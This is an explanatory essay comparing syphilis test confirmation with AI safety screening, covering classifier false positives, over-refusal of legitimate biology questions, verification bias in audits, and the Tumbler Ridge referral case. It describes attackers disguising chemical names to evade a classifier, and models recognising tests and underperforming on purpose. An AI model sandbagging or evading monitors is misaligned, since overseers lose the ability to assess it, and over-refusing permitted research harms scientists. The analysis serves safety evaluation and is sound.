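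Li and colleagues think it unlikely that all 30 undiagnosed patients were healthy, and suggest that some had an early or hidden disease. But most of the 30 were outpatients with no clinical notes, so missing records may explain why many had no diagnosis. For a patient with an unexplained false positive, Li and colleagues propose a blood test for antinuclear antibodies, which are common in autoimmune disease, followed by a wider or narrower set of antibody tests depending on the result. They say other hospitals need to check this procedure before relying on it.

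Doctors have long treated a false positive syphilis test as a possible sign of lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. When they followed apparently healthy people with false positives, they found that some later developed lupus or a related disease. Li and colleagues cite a 1963 study of 113 such people. The American criteria for classifying lupus published in 1982 included a false positive syphilis test as one of the signs if it had lasted at least six months, which excludes most of the reactions that come and go with an infection. A result can therefore be wrong about syphilis and still be an early sign of another disease. A laboratory that reported only "negative for syphilis" would hide that sign from the doctor.

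### Look-alikes that pass both syphilis tests

Nearly all these patients test negative on a treponemal test because their antibodies bind to fats, not to the bacterium. In a study of 50 people with leprosy, 14 tested positive on the RPR and none did on the treponemal test.

The confirmatory test cannot rule out syphilis in someone with yaws, bejel or pinta. The bacteria that cause syphilis, yaws and bejel are so closely related that biologists class them as subspecies of *Treponema pallidum*. Pinta, a rare skin disease of Latin America, comes from a related species. People with these infections make antibodies to the fats and proteins that the bacteria share, so they test positive on both kinds of test.

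Tuddenham and colleagues describe a study of children with suspected yaws, in which researchers found the genetic material of the yaws bacterium in the sores of 24. Of these, 23 were positive on two blood tests for syphilis, the RPR and the TPPA. A laboratory testing only their blood would have reported syphilis in almost every case.

Where yaws is common, a confirmed positive for syphilis can be unreliable even if neither test makes random errors, because both tests also react to yaws. Suppose 200 people in 100,000 have syphilis and 2,000 have yaws, and both tests are positive in 90% of people with syphilis and 95% of people with yaws. The confirmed positives would include 180 people with syphilis and 1,900 with yaws, so only about 9% would be syphilis. A third antibody test would barely change that figure.

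Doctors need another kind of evidence, such as the patient's age, where they have lived and what their sores look like. Even that may not be enough, because according to Papp and colleagues, genetic analysis found the bejel bacterium in some patients diagnosed with syphilis in places where bejel is not normally found. It may have spread through sex. The usual molecular tests detect all three subspecies. Researchers have described a test that can tell them apart, but nobody has validated it on samples from people with syphilis.

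Mistaking one condition for another does the least harm when both call for the same response. Penicillin treats all these infections, so a child with yaws who is treated for syphilis will probably recover. But a syphilis diagnosis could lead the family to suspect sexual abuse, and it would add a case of syphilis to the official count.

### Legitimate questions that look dangerous

The benign conversations that are easiest to clear resemble dangerous ones only in their wording. A thriller writer may mention nerve gas, or a student may ask how a historical epidemic spread. A quick classifier may flag the words, but a stronger one that reads the whole exchange can usually clear the conversation.

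A scientist doing the same work as an attacker is much harder to clear. A vaccine developer and someone trying to make a weapon may both need to know why a virus is not growing in the laboratory. If they ask in the same words, no test of the text can tell them apart.

One way to measure how often this blocks legitimate work is to look at refusals on technical questions. On the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High biology threshold, the gap between Astra's raw score and its score with refusals counted as correct shows roughly what share of the questions it declined to answer fully:

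| Questions | Share declined |
| --- | --- |
| Errors in commonly published laboratory methods | 4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 7% |
| Errors in methods that scientists had used in their own laboratories | 15% |
| Practical knowledge about the stages of making a biological threat | 27% |

Astra declined most often on the test about biological threats, so its refusals partly track danger. But the 15% is for questions about methods that working scientists wrote down from their own research, in fields including genetics and protein engineering. A scientist asking for help with a failed experiment could expect a refusal or an incomplete answer to about one such question in seven. The questions are not a random sample of laboratory work, and some of the virology questions may deserve caution. OpenAI attributes the refusals to the model's training, so separate classifiers on the live product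 could block more.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* sorts prompts into benign, dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes) and high-risk. Sol refused 1% of the benign prompts, which is more reassuring, but these are the easier cases, and most hard look-alikes would be in the dual-use group. In a separate protein-design test, Sol refused the highest-level planning steps, although it did better than any other model on the tasks it accepted.

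OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But in SecureBio's biology results, Astra refused more harmless prompts than Sol. Both can be true, because OpenAI's comparison covers sensitive topics in general. Biology may be a small part of these, so refusals of harmless biology requests could rise while the average falls, leaving biologists worse off.

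A very low overall refusal rate can have the same problem. Anthropic's final screen refused 0.05% of queries. If biologists sent 1% of all queries and received all the refusals, they would be refused 5% of the time.

Even work meant to make medicines safe can produce benign look-alikes. A medicinal chemist predicts which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them, but a poisoner could use the same prediction to choose one. OpenAI tests GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for biology and drug discovery, on skills that include toxicity. A classifier that blocked every detailed discussion of toxicity would block a normal part of making medicines.

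Security work may be harder still, because defenders often have to carry out an attack to prove that a flaw is real. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a browser and building a working attack, then 12 more adapting it to the official release. OpenAI asked the model to write a report and patches for the browser's developers only after that work was finished. A monitor covering only the first 41 hours would have correctly detected an attack but misclassified its purpose.

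Developers sometimes deal with this by blocking an activity for nearly everyone. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra at launch was limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws, with exploit creation blocked. A classifier that enforced this rule perfectly would still stop every honest security tester who needed an exploit. Those blocks would be correct under the rule, so the false positive rate would not include them.

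### Using identity as a second test

Trusted access addresses these cases by adding evidence from outside the conversation. Before giving an organisation access to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI checks that the organisation does legitimate research, has suitable oversight and can control who uses the model. Companies and research institutes also go through business verification. The model still refuses clearly malicious requests. OpenAI does not use automatic monitors to block the model's replies in real time, but it does look for misuse afterwards, using classifiers and, in some cases, specialist reviewers.

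Removing the real-time block makes sense given the base rate. Suppose a screen catches 90% of harmful exchanges. If ten in a million exchanges with the general public are harmful and the screen falsely flags 0.05% of the rest, about 2% of its flags would be correct. Among approved biologists, the base rate might fall to one in a million and the false-flag rate might rise to 5%, since these users discuss pathogens every day. Only about one flag in 55,000 would then be correct, and blocking on each flag would ruin the product for almost no gain in safety.

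An identity check is useful because its errors have different causes from those of a text classifier. A virologist wrongly flagged by the classifier can usually prove where they work. However, an attacker with a stolen account, or a dishonest employee at an approved laboratory, would pass the identity check and face fewer barriers afterwards. OpenAI therefore requires customers to remove access for people who no longer need it and to guard against misuse by insiders. It can also withdraw the model.

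The scheme also leaves out people who have a good reason to ask but cannot prove it. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small institute may have no organisation to vouch for them. Android Central reports that even approved defenders in OpenAI's trusted Daybreak programme would have to wait for access to Astra's more advanced cyber tools.

Health departments use a simpler version of the same remedy. They often keep records of people known to have biological false positives, which helps doctors interpret later reactive tests. These records can become outdated because the false positive may fade or the person may later catch syphilis. Approval to use a model can also become outdated when a laboratory changes its research or staff, and OpenAI says it tries to monitor for such changes.

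### Whether danger tests measure general ability

A model can also be a benign look-alike. If it scores well on a test of dangerous biology because it is good at biology in general, the score may not show that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

Early evidence pointed to a large overlap. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared dozens of language models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Those models are now several generations old, but the results that OpenAI published for Sol and Astra allow a more recent, much smaller comparison:

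| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking into software like that used inside OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
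| SecureBio's test of rare specialist biology | 67.6% | 61.6% |

Astra improved greatly in cyber but little or not at all on most of the biology tests. If all these tests measured a single general ability, it should have improved on all of them, so the table suggests that the biology tests measure something more specific than overall intelligence. A comparison of two models is not conclusive, however, and SecureBio's scores leave out the questions a model refused, which could distort the comparison.

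Tests for biological danger do not separate harmful biology from useful biology nearly as well. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by giving GPT-5.5 extra training in beneficial life sciences, but no specific training in virology or in making biological threats. The new model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of the six tests OpenAI used to assess biological danger, all except virology troubleshooting. Some of the gain may come from GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answering questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse, but better general biology skills more likely explain much of it.

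OpenAI counts Labwork Bench, which asks how changes to a laboratory procedure affect its outcome, as a measure of benefit. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. OpenAI counts TroubleshootingBench, which asks models to find and fix errors in laboratory procedures, as a measure of danger. A model that improves at one will probably improve at the other, because both test understanding of laboratory procedures.

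A high score can still be a true positive despite this overlap. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that could help novices create known threats, and a novice may lack the skill to fix failed experiments. In that case, the model's general ability is a cause of the danger, and the developer is right to flag the model. The model is a look-alike only if its skill does not help novices in practice, for instance because they cannot describe the problem or carry out the advice.

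The tests for the Critical threshold measure the danger less directly. They use harmless stand-ins, including an ordinary human protein and viruses that infect only bacteria, because a realistic test could be dangerous to run. A model built to design medicines might do very well on these tests. A high score would therefore be weak evidence of danger, but a low score is more informative if the harmful task is harder than the stand-in.

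The table below shows which look-alikes an ordinary second test can remove:

| Look-alike | Does the usual second test remove it? | What else could |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lupus antibodies in a syphilis test | Yes, the treponemal test is usually negative | |
| Yaws in a syphilis test | No, both tests react | History, or a molecular test that separates the subspecies |
| A story that mentions a weapon | Usually, if a stronger classifier reads the context | |
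| A scientist's question that an attacker might also ask | No, the text is the same | Evidence of who is asking and why |
| A model that remembers old benchmark answers | Yes, if the questions are new | |
| A model that is good at biology but no help to a novice | Not if the second test is also written | A trial in which novices do laboratory work |

### What a laboratory has to report

When a second test contradicts the first or is inconclusive, the recipient needs more than "positive" or "negative". Papp and colleagues ask laboratories to list every test they used, give and interpret each result, and, where appropriate, name the testing sequence behind the interpretation. For example, either sequence could produce a reactive treponemal test with a nonreactive nontreponemal one, but the traditional sequence would do so only if someone had ordered an extra test.

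The final report must include the results of tests done by an outside laboratory, because results that arrive separately are easy to miss or match to the wrong patient. If any of these tests are unfinished, a preliminary report should say which. Laboratories must also state the exact titre, not just that it is above or below a limit, because a doctor who sees only ">1:64" cannot tell whether the next result has risen fourfold. If a laboratory changes its testing sequence, it should explain how this affects what the results mean.

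Public health officials also distinguish between probable and confirmed cases when they count syphilis cases. A probable case has symptoms that fit the stage of syphilis and supporting results from blood tests. A confirmed case also needs direct evidence of the bacterium, for instance from a microscope or a molecular test. Someone who is positive on both antibody tests can therefore still count only as a probable case, and more antibody tests would not change that.

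### How a system card compares

OpenAI's card for Astra does many of the things that CDC asks of a laboratory. This comparison covers the biology rating:

| What CDC asks for | What OpenAI reports for Astra |
| --- | --- |
| Every test, including outside ones | Ten tests, two of which it is retiring, plus SecureBio's results. It mentions red-teaming and earlier laboratory trials without giving their results there |
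| Exact results | Scores for each test, with refusal-adjusted scores for the four High tests |
| An interpretation of each result | Whether the score passed a warning threshold, and usually how OpenAI chose that threshold |
| The sequence used | No rule for how many tests must pass. OpenAI rated Astra High after three of four did |
| Tests still to come | A statement that further laboratory trials may change the rating, with no date |
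| Changes in method | Reasons for retiring two tests, and descriptions of the replacements |

The key wording is that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology. In CDC's terms, this is closer to a probable case than a confirmed one. The opening of the card's Preparedness section blurs that distinction by saying that OpenAI "determined" that Astra reaches Critical in cyber and High in biology, as if the evidence for both were equally strong.

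The cyber rating has much more direct support. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into real, widely used software without giving it ideas, which is more like seeing the bacterium under a microscope than detecting antibodies. But Irregular, the outside tester, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and both versions of the Critical threshold refer to hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's own tests may have used easier targets or allowed more computing. The card reports both findings without reconciling them, whereas a syphilis laboratory with discordant results would run another test or explain the difference.

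Comparisons between models can also mislead if the tasks differ. SecureBio originally reported that Sol achieved 82% of the published performance when asked to rebuild biological AI tools from scientific papers. OpenAI's later card reports that, on the same six tasks, a version of Astra without refusal training scored 83% and Sol scored 69%. Comparing Astra's 83% with Sol's original 82% would suggest almost no progress, but the gap on matching tasks is 14 percentage points. CDC's rule that doctors should use the same type of test each time they monitor a patient guards against this kind of error.

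In 2025, critics of developers' reports made a more basic complaint that companies published strong results and then called their models safe without explaining why, so readers could not check the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its biology tests, yet OpenAI put it just below the High threshold and did not say what score would have met it. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human scores to compare them with.

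Astra's card addresses part of this complaint. It uses the 80th percentile of experts as the comparison point for three of its four High tests, and it treats strong results as a reason for safeguards. It also gives an argument for its negative finding on the human protein test, in which the model receives measurements for about half the mutations and has to predict the rest. OpenAI reasons that this is easier than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably has limited ability at the harder task. Astra's best score was 0.40, against a warning threshold of 0.60.

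That is the kind of explanation the critics wanted, but it covers only part of the threat. OpenAI names creative ideas and the design of new pathogens as two obstacles to reaching the Critical level in biology. All four of its current Critical tests measure design or prediction, so low scores on them are weak evidence of whether the model could think of a new threat. OpenAI says it is working with outside experts to cover more routes to harm. The reporting is also uneven across subjects. For AI self-improvement, the card lists Astra's score on finding bugs in research experiments as 78.05%, below the threshold for High, but the test description does not give the threshold.

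The August announcement about Astra is a better model for reporting a capability before confirmation. OpenAI published it the day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. In it, OpenAI quoted the definition of that level, described the results as preliminary, and explained which work it was pausing and which outside groups it planned to involve. But it gave no scores, so readers could not judge how close the decision was. In its next update, which described its preparations for release, OpenAI promised more detail in the system card at launch. The three documents resemble a laboratory's preliminary and final reports, except that the first contained no test results.

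### A model report

The report below is about an invented model, Model K, whose flag for biological risk has not been confirmed. All the figures are invented too.

> **Model K biological capability report, 3 March**
>
> We have flagged, but not confirmed, that Model K may be able to give people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. On written tests, it scored 58% on virology troubleshooting (warning score 45%), 49% on unpublished laboratory methods (warning score 40%) and 38% on published methods (warning score 54%). Counting refusals as correct does not move any result across its warning score. Before testing began, we decided that passing any one warning score would send a model for further testing. Six biologists each spent four hours questioning a version of the model that does not refuse. Four thought it would help a novice and two did not. We do not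 count this as confirmation, because the experts judged written answers, as the first tests did. Model K improved by a similar amount on ordinary biology questions, so its scores may reflect general skill that a novice could not put to use. We estimate about a 50% chance that the model has the capability. We started from 40%, based on its predecessor, and assumed that the written tests flag 90% of models with the capability and 60% of those without it. All three numbers are partly judgement. We are applying the full protections for this capability now, and researchers whose work is blocked can apply for trusted access. A laboratory trial with 45 novices using the model and 45 without it will end on 30 September. It is large enough to detect a fivefold increase in success but would probably miss a doubling. We will publish the result and a new estimate by 31 October, whatever the trial finds.

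## Checking whether a two-stage screen works in use

The estimate for Model K assumed that the written tests flag 90% of models that have the capability. To measure a rate like that, developers have to look for cases among the items their tests did not flag, which they don't normally do in a two-stage screen.

### How checking only flagged items misleads

Suppose a million conversations include 100 harmful ones, and the first-pass test escalates only 40 of those. The confirmatory test then flags 38 of the 40. Reviewers who read every escalated conversation would find 40 harmful ones, 38 of them flagged, and report a sensitivity of 95%. The screen's real sensitivity is 38%, because the other 60 harmful conversations never reached the confirmatory test or the reviewers. Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks an item's true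 status.

The positive predictive value (PPV) takes much less work to measure than sensitivity. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines which cases get checked. A developer could therefore estimate the PPV to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400 final flags, without looking at any unflagged traffic.

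Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for verification bias in 1983. It requires a reviewed sample of unflagged items as well as flagged ones. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaginary programme that scans 500 people for cancer and confirms the results by biopsy:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
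| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction applies each group's biopsy results to everyone in that group. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which suggests 67 cancers among those 100 people. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan did, which suggests 50 among those 400. As a formula:

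corrected sensitivity = F ÷ (F + U)

F is the number of flagged items multiplied by the share of reviewed flagged items that are true cases. U is the same product for unflagged items. Here the corrected sensitivity is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%. The same method raises the specificity from 58% to 91%, so the scan is specific but not very sensitive, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors biopsied the 40 people with normal scans because they had symptoms, cancer would be more common among them than among the other 360, and the estimate of 50 would be too high.

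The corrected figure also depends heavily on very few people. The sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. They calculated that a single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%.

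### Reviewing unflagged items

The simplest check on a live screen is to read a random sample of what it left unflagged, but the sample may contain nothing harmful even when the screen misses many harmful exchanges. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three there could still be about 3,000 harmful ones per million. Anthropic's final screen flagged about 500 exchanges per million. Even if all 500 were harmful, that review result would be consistent with any sensitivity from 14% to 100%.

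Reviewers have to read many unflagged conversations to set a useful limit on how many harmful ones the screen misses. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a screen with 90% sensitivity misses 10 harmful conversations per million. To show that it misses no more than that, reviewers would have to read 300,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours.

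Reviewers can find more missed cases for the same effort by sampling heavily just below the first-pass threshold. They then have to weight the results, because they have read a larger share of some groups than of others. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend the Begg and Greenes correction to several tests, which suits a two-stage screen.

Here is an invented audit of the earlier million-item example, using the 99.9% specific confirmatory test with independent errors:

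| Group | Items | Reviewed | Harmful items found | Estimated harmful items in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by both tests | 140 | 140 | 90 | 90 |
| Escalated, then cleared | 49,950 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Just below the first threshold | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Everything else | 899,910 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 90 ÷ 110, or 82%. But even if reviewers find no harmful items in their sample from the last group, that group could still contain about 135, which would lower the sensitivity to 37%. This audit would take about 1,000 hours, and most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the group with the smallest share of items reviewed.

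Successful attackers are likely to be in that last group. A well-disguised request scores far below the threshold, so sampling near the threshold gives little information about disguises that the test cannot detect at all. Such sampling mainly helps a developer decide whether to move the threshold.

### Inserting known cases

Because real cases are rare, a developer can test the live screen by sending its own harmful examples through it and counting how many it flags. If the screen catches 285 of 300, its sensitivity to such examples is between about 92% and 97%. Finding 300 real cases at a base rate of one in 10,000 would mean searching three million conversations.

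The inserted examples have to go through the whole process, including any human review, and reviewers should not know which ones they are. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing real ones, and the inserted examples can measure how often they do.

Realistic test cases are hard to choose. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that studies which recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to include patients whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. Inserted test cases can have the same problem, which is called spectrum bias. If a screen catches 95% of plain harmful requests but only 40% of disguised ones, and half of real harmful requests are disguised, its true sensitivity is about 68%, but a test set of only plain requests would give 95%.

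Attacks by people trying to win a bounty are closer to the hard cases. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold of one system so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal collections. When they compared detectors on about 7,000 stored exchanges, they included only attackers whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers, so a detector could not score well by learning a particular attacker's habits in training.

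In about 1.4% of those exchanges, a harmful answer got past the best probe. An attack can also fail because the model refuses or gives a vague answer, so this figure doesn't imply that the probe's sensitivity was 98.6%. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point in the reply, and they note that this may understate how many attacks succeeded.

### Deciding which items are harmful

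All these checks need a reference standard, which for conversations is usually somebody's judgement, and experts often disagree. In OpenAI's 2025 work on sensitive conversations, mental health clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If two reviewers are equally accurate and make independent errors, 75% agreement means each is right about 85% of the time. A majority vote of three such reviewers would be right about 94% of the time. Real reviewers probably struggle with the same ambiguous replies, so a vote would help less.

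As with the two syphilis sequences, agreement can look much better than it is when nearly every item is negative. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks ten as harmful, with only five in common. They agree on 990 of the 1,000, or 99%, yet each rejects half of what the other calls harmful. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Developers should therefore report how often reviewers agree on the items that at least one of them marked as harmful.

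Mistakes in the labels limit the specificity anyone can measure. Suppose graders label 10,000 conversations harmless and are wrong about 1% of them. A perfect screen would flag the 100 harmful ones, but the graders would count those flags as false alarms and measure its specificity as 99%. The earlier example needed a joint false positive rate of about one in 100,000, which nobody could demonstrate with labels this unreliable. A second panel could quickly re-read the 100 conversations on which the screen and the graders disagree, but it would miss any harmful conversations that both had called harmless.

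The opposite mistake makes sensitivity look too low. If graders wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, a million conversations will contain about 1,000 false cases alongside the 100 real ones. A screen that catches 90 of the real ones would then seem to have a sensitivity of about 8% instead of 90%.

AI models can label far more items than people can. In Anthropic's bounty tests, a language model wrote a scoring guide for each forbidden question, and the graders checked each answer against it using several model calls. Such a grader may be more consistent than a group of people, but it can also repeat the same mistake. If it comes from the same family of models as the classifier, or learned from the same definition of harm, the two may share errors, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

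Checking positives with a better reference test than negatives creates another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Its example is a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the standard X-ray examination of the blood vessels, and the researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. A developer would risk the same bias if experts read its flagged conversations while a quick automatic grader checked the unflagged ones.

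### How quickly the results go out of date

Users change their requests to avoid an AI screen, so sensitivity figures from old studies may no longer hold. A syphilis laboratory can rely on figures that are decades old because patients do not change their antibodies to avoid the test. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got past an older classifier by having the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with those of harmless ones, such as food flavourings. The classifier was given only the model's replies, which did not show what the substitutes stood for.

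Disguises like this make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack that fragmented and disguised the text, and to 49% under another. Because the loss varies, attackers have a reason to keep looking for a disguise that preserves more of the model's ability. A developer therefore has to keep adding new attacks to its inserted cases. If it reuses last year's attacks, the screen's score on them may stay high while its sensitivity to current attacks falls.

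A probe's measured accuracy does not carry over to the next model. A shift in traffic can also change the PPV, even if both tests work as before. If the share of harmful exchanges halves and the false alarm rate stays the same, a PPV of 50% falls to 33%.

Developers can watch for such changes by tracking the escalation rate and the share of escalated items that stay flagged. A sudden rise in final flags could come from more attackers, a new harmless use of the product, or a fault in an updated classifier. Reading 100 of the newly flagged items would usually identify the cause, which can't be determined from the rate alone.

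Tests of a model's capabilities go out of date in a different way, because the models outgrow them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing dangers on a single scale of severity. Their tests detect each level at some rate, r, and evaluators take the most severe danger they detect as their estimate. If r is constant, the chance that the tests still show no sign that a model has crossed a threshold is:

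chance of a miss = e^(−r × d)

Here d is how far the model has moved past the threshold. With r equal to 1, the chance of a miss is 37% when the model is one unit past the threshold and 5% when it is three units past. If the tests are half as sensitive, the chance at three units is 22%. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current limit of models' abilities and tests for more severe dangers. The formula shows why a developer that waits to build harder tests may detect a crossing late. Its single scale is a big simplification, though, since a model can improve greatly at hacking and hardly at all in biology.

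### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a blood sample, which reacts the same way whether it comes from a patient or a quality check, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a model could spot a test for hacking ability and do badly on purpose, leading its developer to choose weaker security than needed.

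Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those it recognises. Testers would see misbehaviour in 2% of tests, and running ten times as many tests would only make them more confident in that wrong figure.

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra showed that deliberate underperformance can be hard to catch. Even a monitor that finds only one deliberate error in ten could expose a model that made hundreds of them, but only if it very rarely flagged accidental errors as deliberate.

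Developers have several partial remedies. They can train a model further on the task to bring out an ability it is hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work for known types of software flaw, but not for superhuman abilities, because nobody has examples to train on. Testers can also set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model seems able to do harm unobserved. They learn something important if the model misbehaves, but a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the trap.

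Evaluators can also build tests from real conversations. OpenAI has a new model write replies to past conversations, and since real users wrote the messages, they should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than an invented scenario would. The method works less well for dangerous capabilities, since few ordinary conversations include an attempt to build a weapon or break into a network.

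### The Tumbler Ridge case

Later events sometimes reveal a missed case. In June 2025, eight months before a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account during scans for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account. It also considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026).

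On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, and six people at the local secondary school. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

The automated screen flagged the account, and human reviewers confirmed that the user had broken the rules. The failure came later, when OpenAI decided not to tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". O’Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to cover users who pose a risk without discussing a target, a method or a time, and that it would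 have referred the account under the new criteria.

OpenAI seems to have begun revising the criteria before the attack, since O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago". The letter does not mention any review of accounts OpenAI had already banned. When a developer lowers a threshold, it can recheck recent cases that fell just short of the old one. Doing so here might have brought the account back to someone's attention.

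The ban also failed to end the user's access, because she opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. When an operator bans people, it can lose track of those it has most reason to watch, and the screen's records will then contain no further warning signs from them.

Outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was, because nobody has published the conversations. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and alleges that the company's reviewers recommended a referral but its leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested that claim. If it is true, the reviewers recognised the danger and the failure lay with the people who overruled them. In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case (The Canadian Press, 2026,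 *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The case shows that the old threshold could miss someone who went on to kill, but we can't tell where the threshold should have been without knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Suppose there were 1,000 similar accounts, including one attacker's. Referring them all would give a PPV of 0.1%. If the police could prevent the attack half the time, there would be about 2,000 needless police reports for each attack prevented, and the referrals would be worthwhile only if preventing an attack outweighed that harm. Many people would accept that for eight lives. With 100,000 similar accounts, preventing one attack would take about 200,000 needless reports, and the police could not investigate them all properly.

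IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, describes a Florida case with a different outcome. A man told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Local police visited the woman and learned that she had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. Those messages were evidence from outside the chat that confirmed the danger. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, because the police stepped in.

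OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, so the number could reflect a lower threshold, more users or more threats. Readers cannot calculate a PPV without knowing how many accounts OpenAI reviewed and what the police found.

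OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a four-step process: automated detection, review by trained staff, a deeper investigation of serious cases, and a decision about whether to notify the police. If each step kept 90% of the truly dangerous users, about 66% would reach the police. Cases lost at the first step are hard to find, but OpenAI can trace those lost later because its staff have already looked at them. Independent experts who don't know what OpenAI decided could re-read a random sample of accounts that it banned but did not refer, and record how many they would have reported. That figure would be better evidence of OpenAI's threshold for referral than the number of referrals, and OpenAI could include it in its first Community Safety Report, planned for early 2027.
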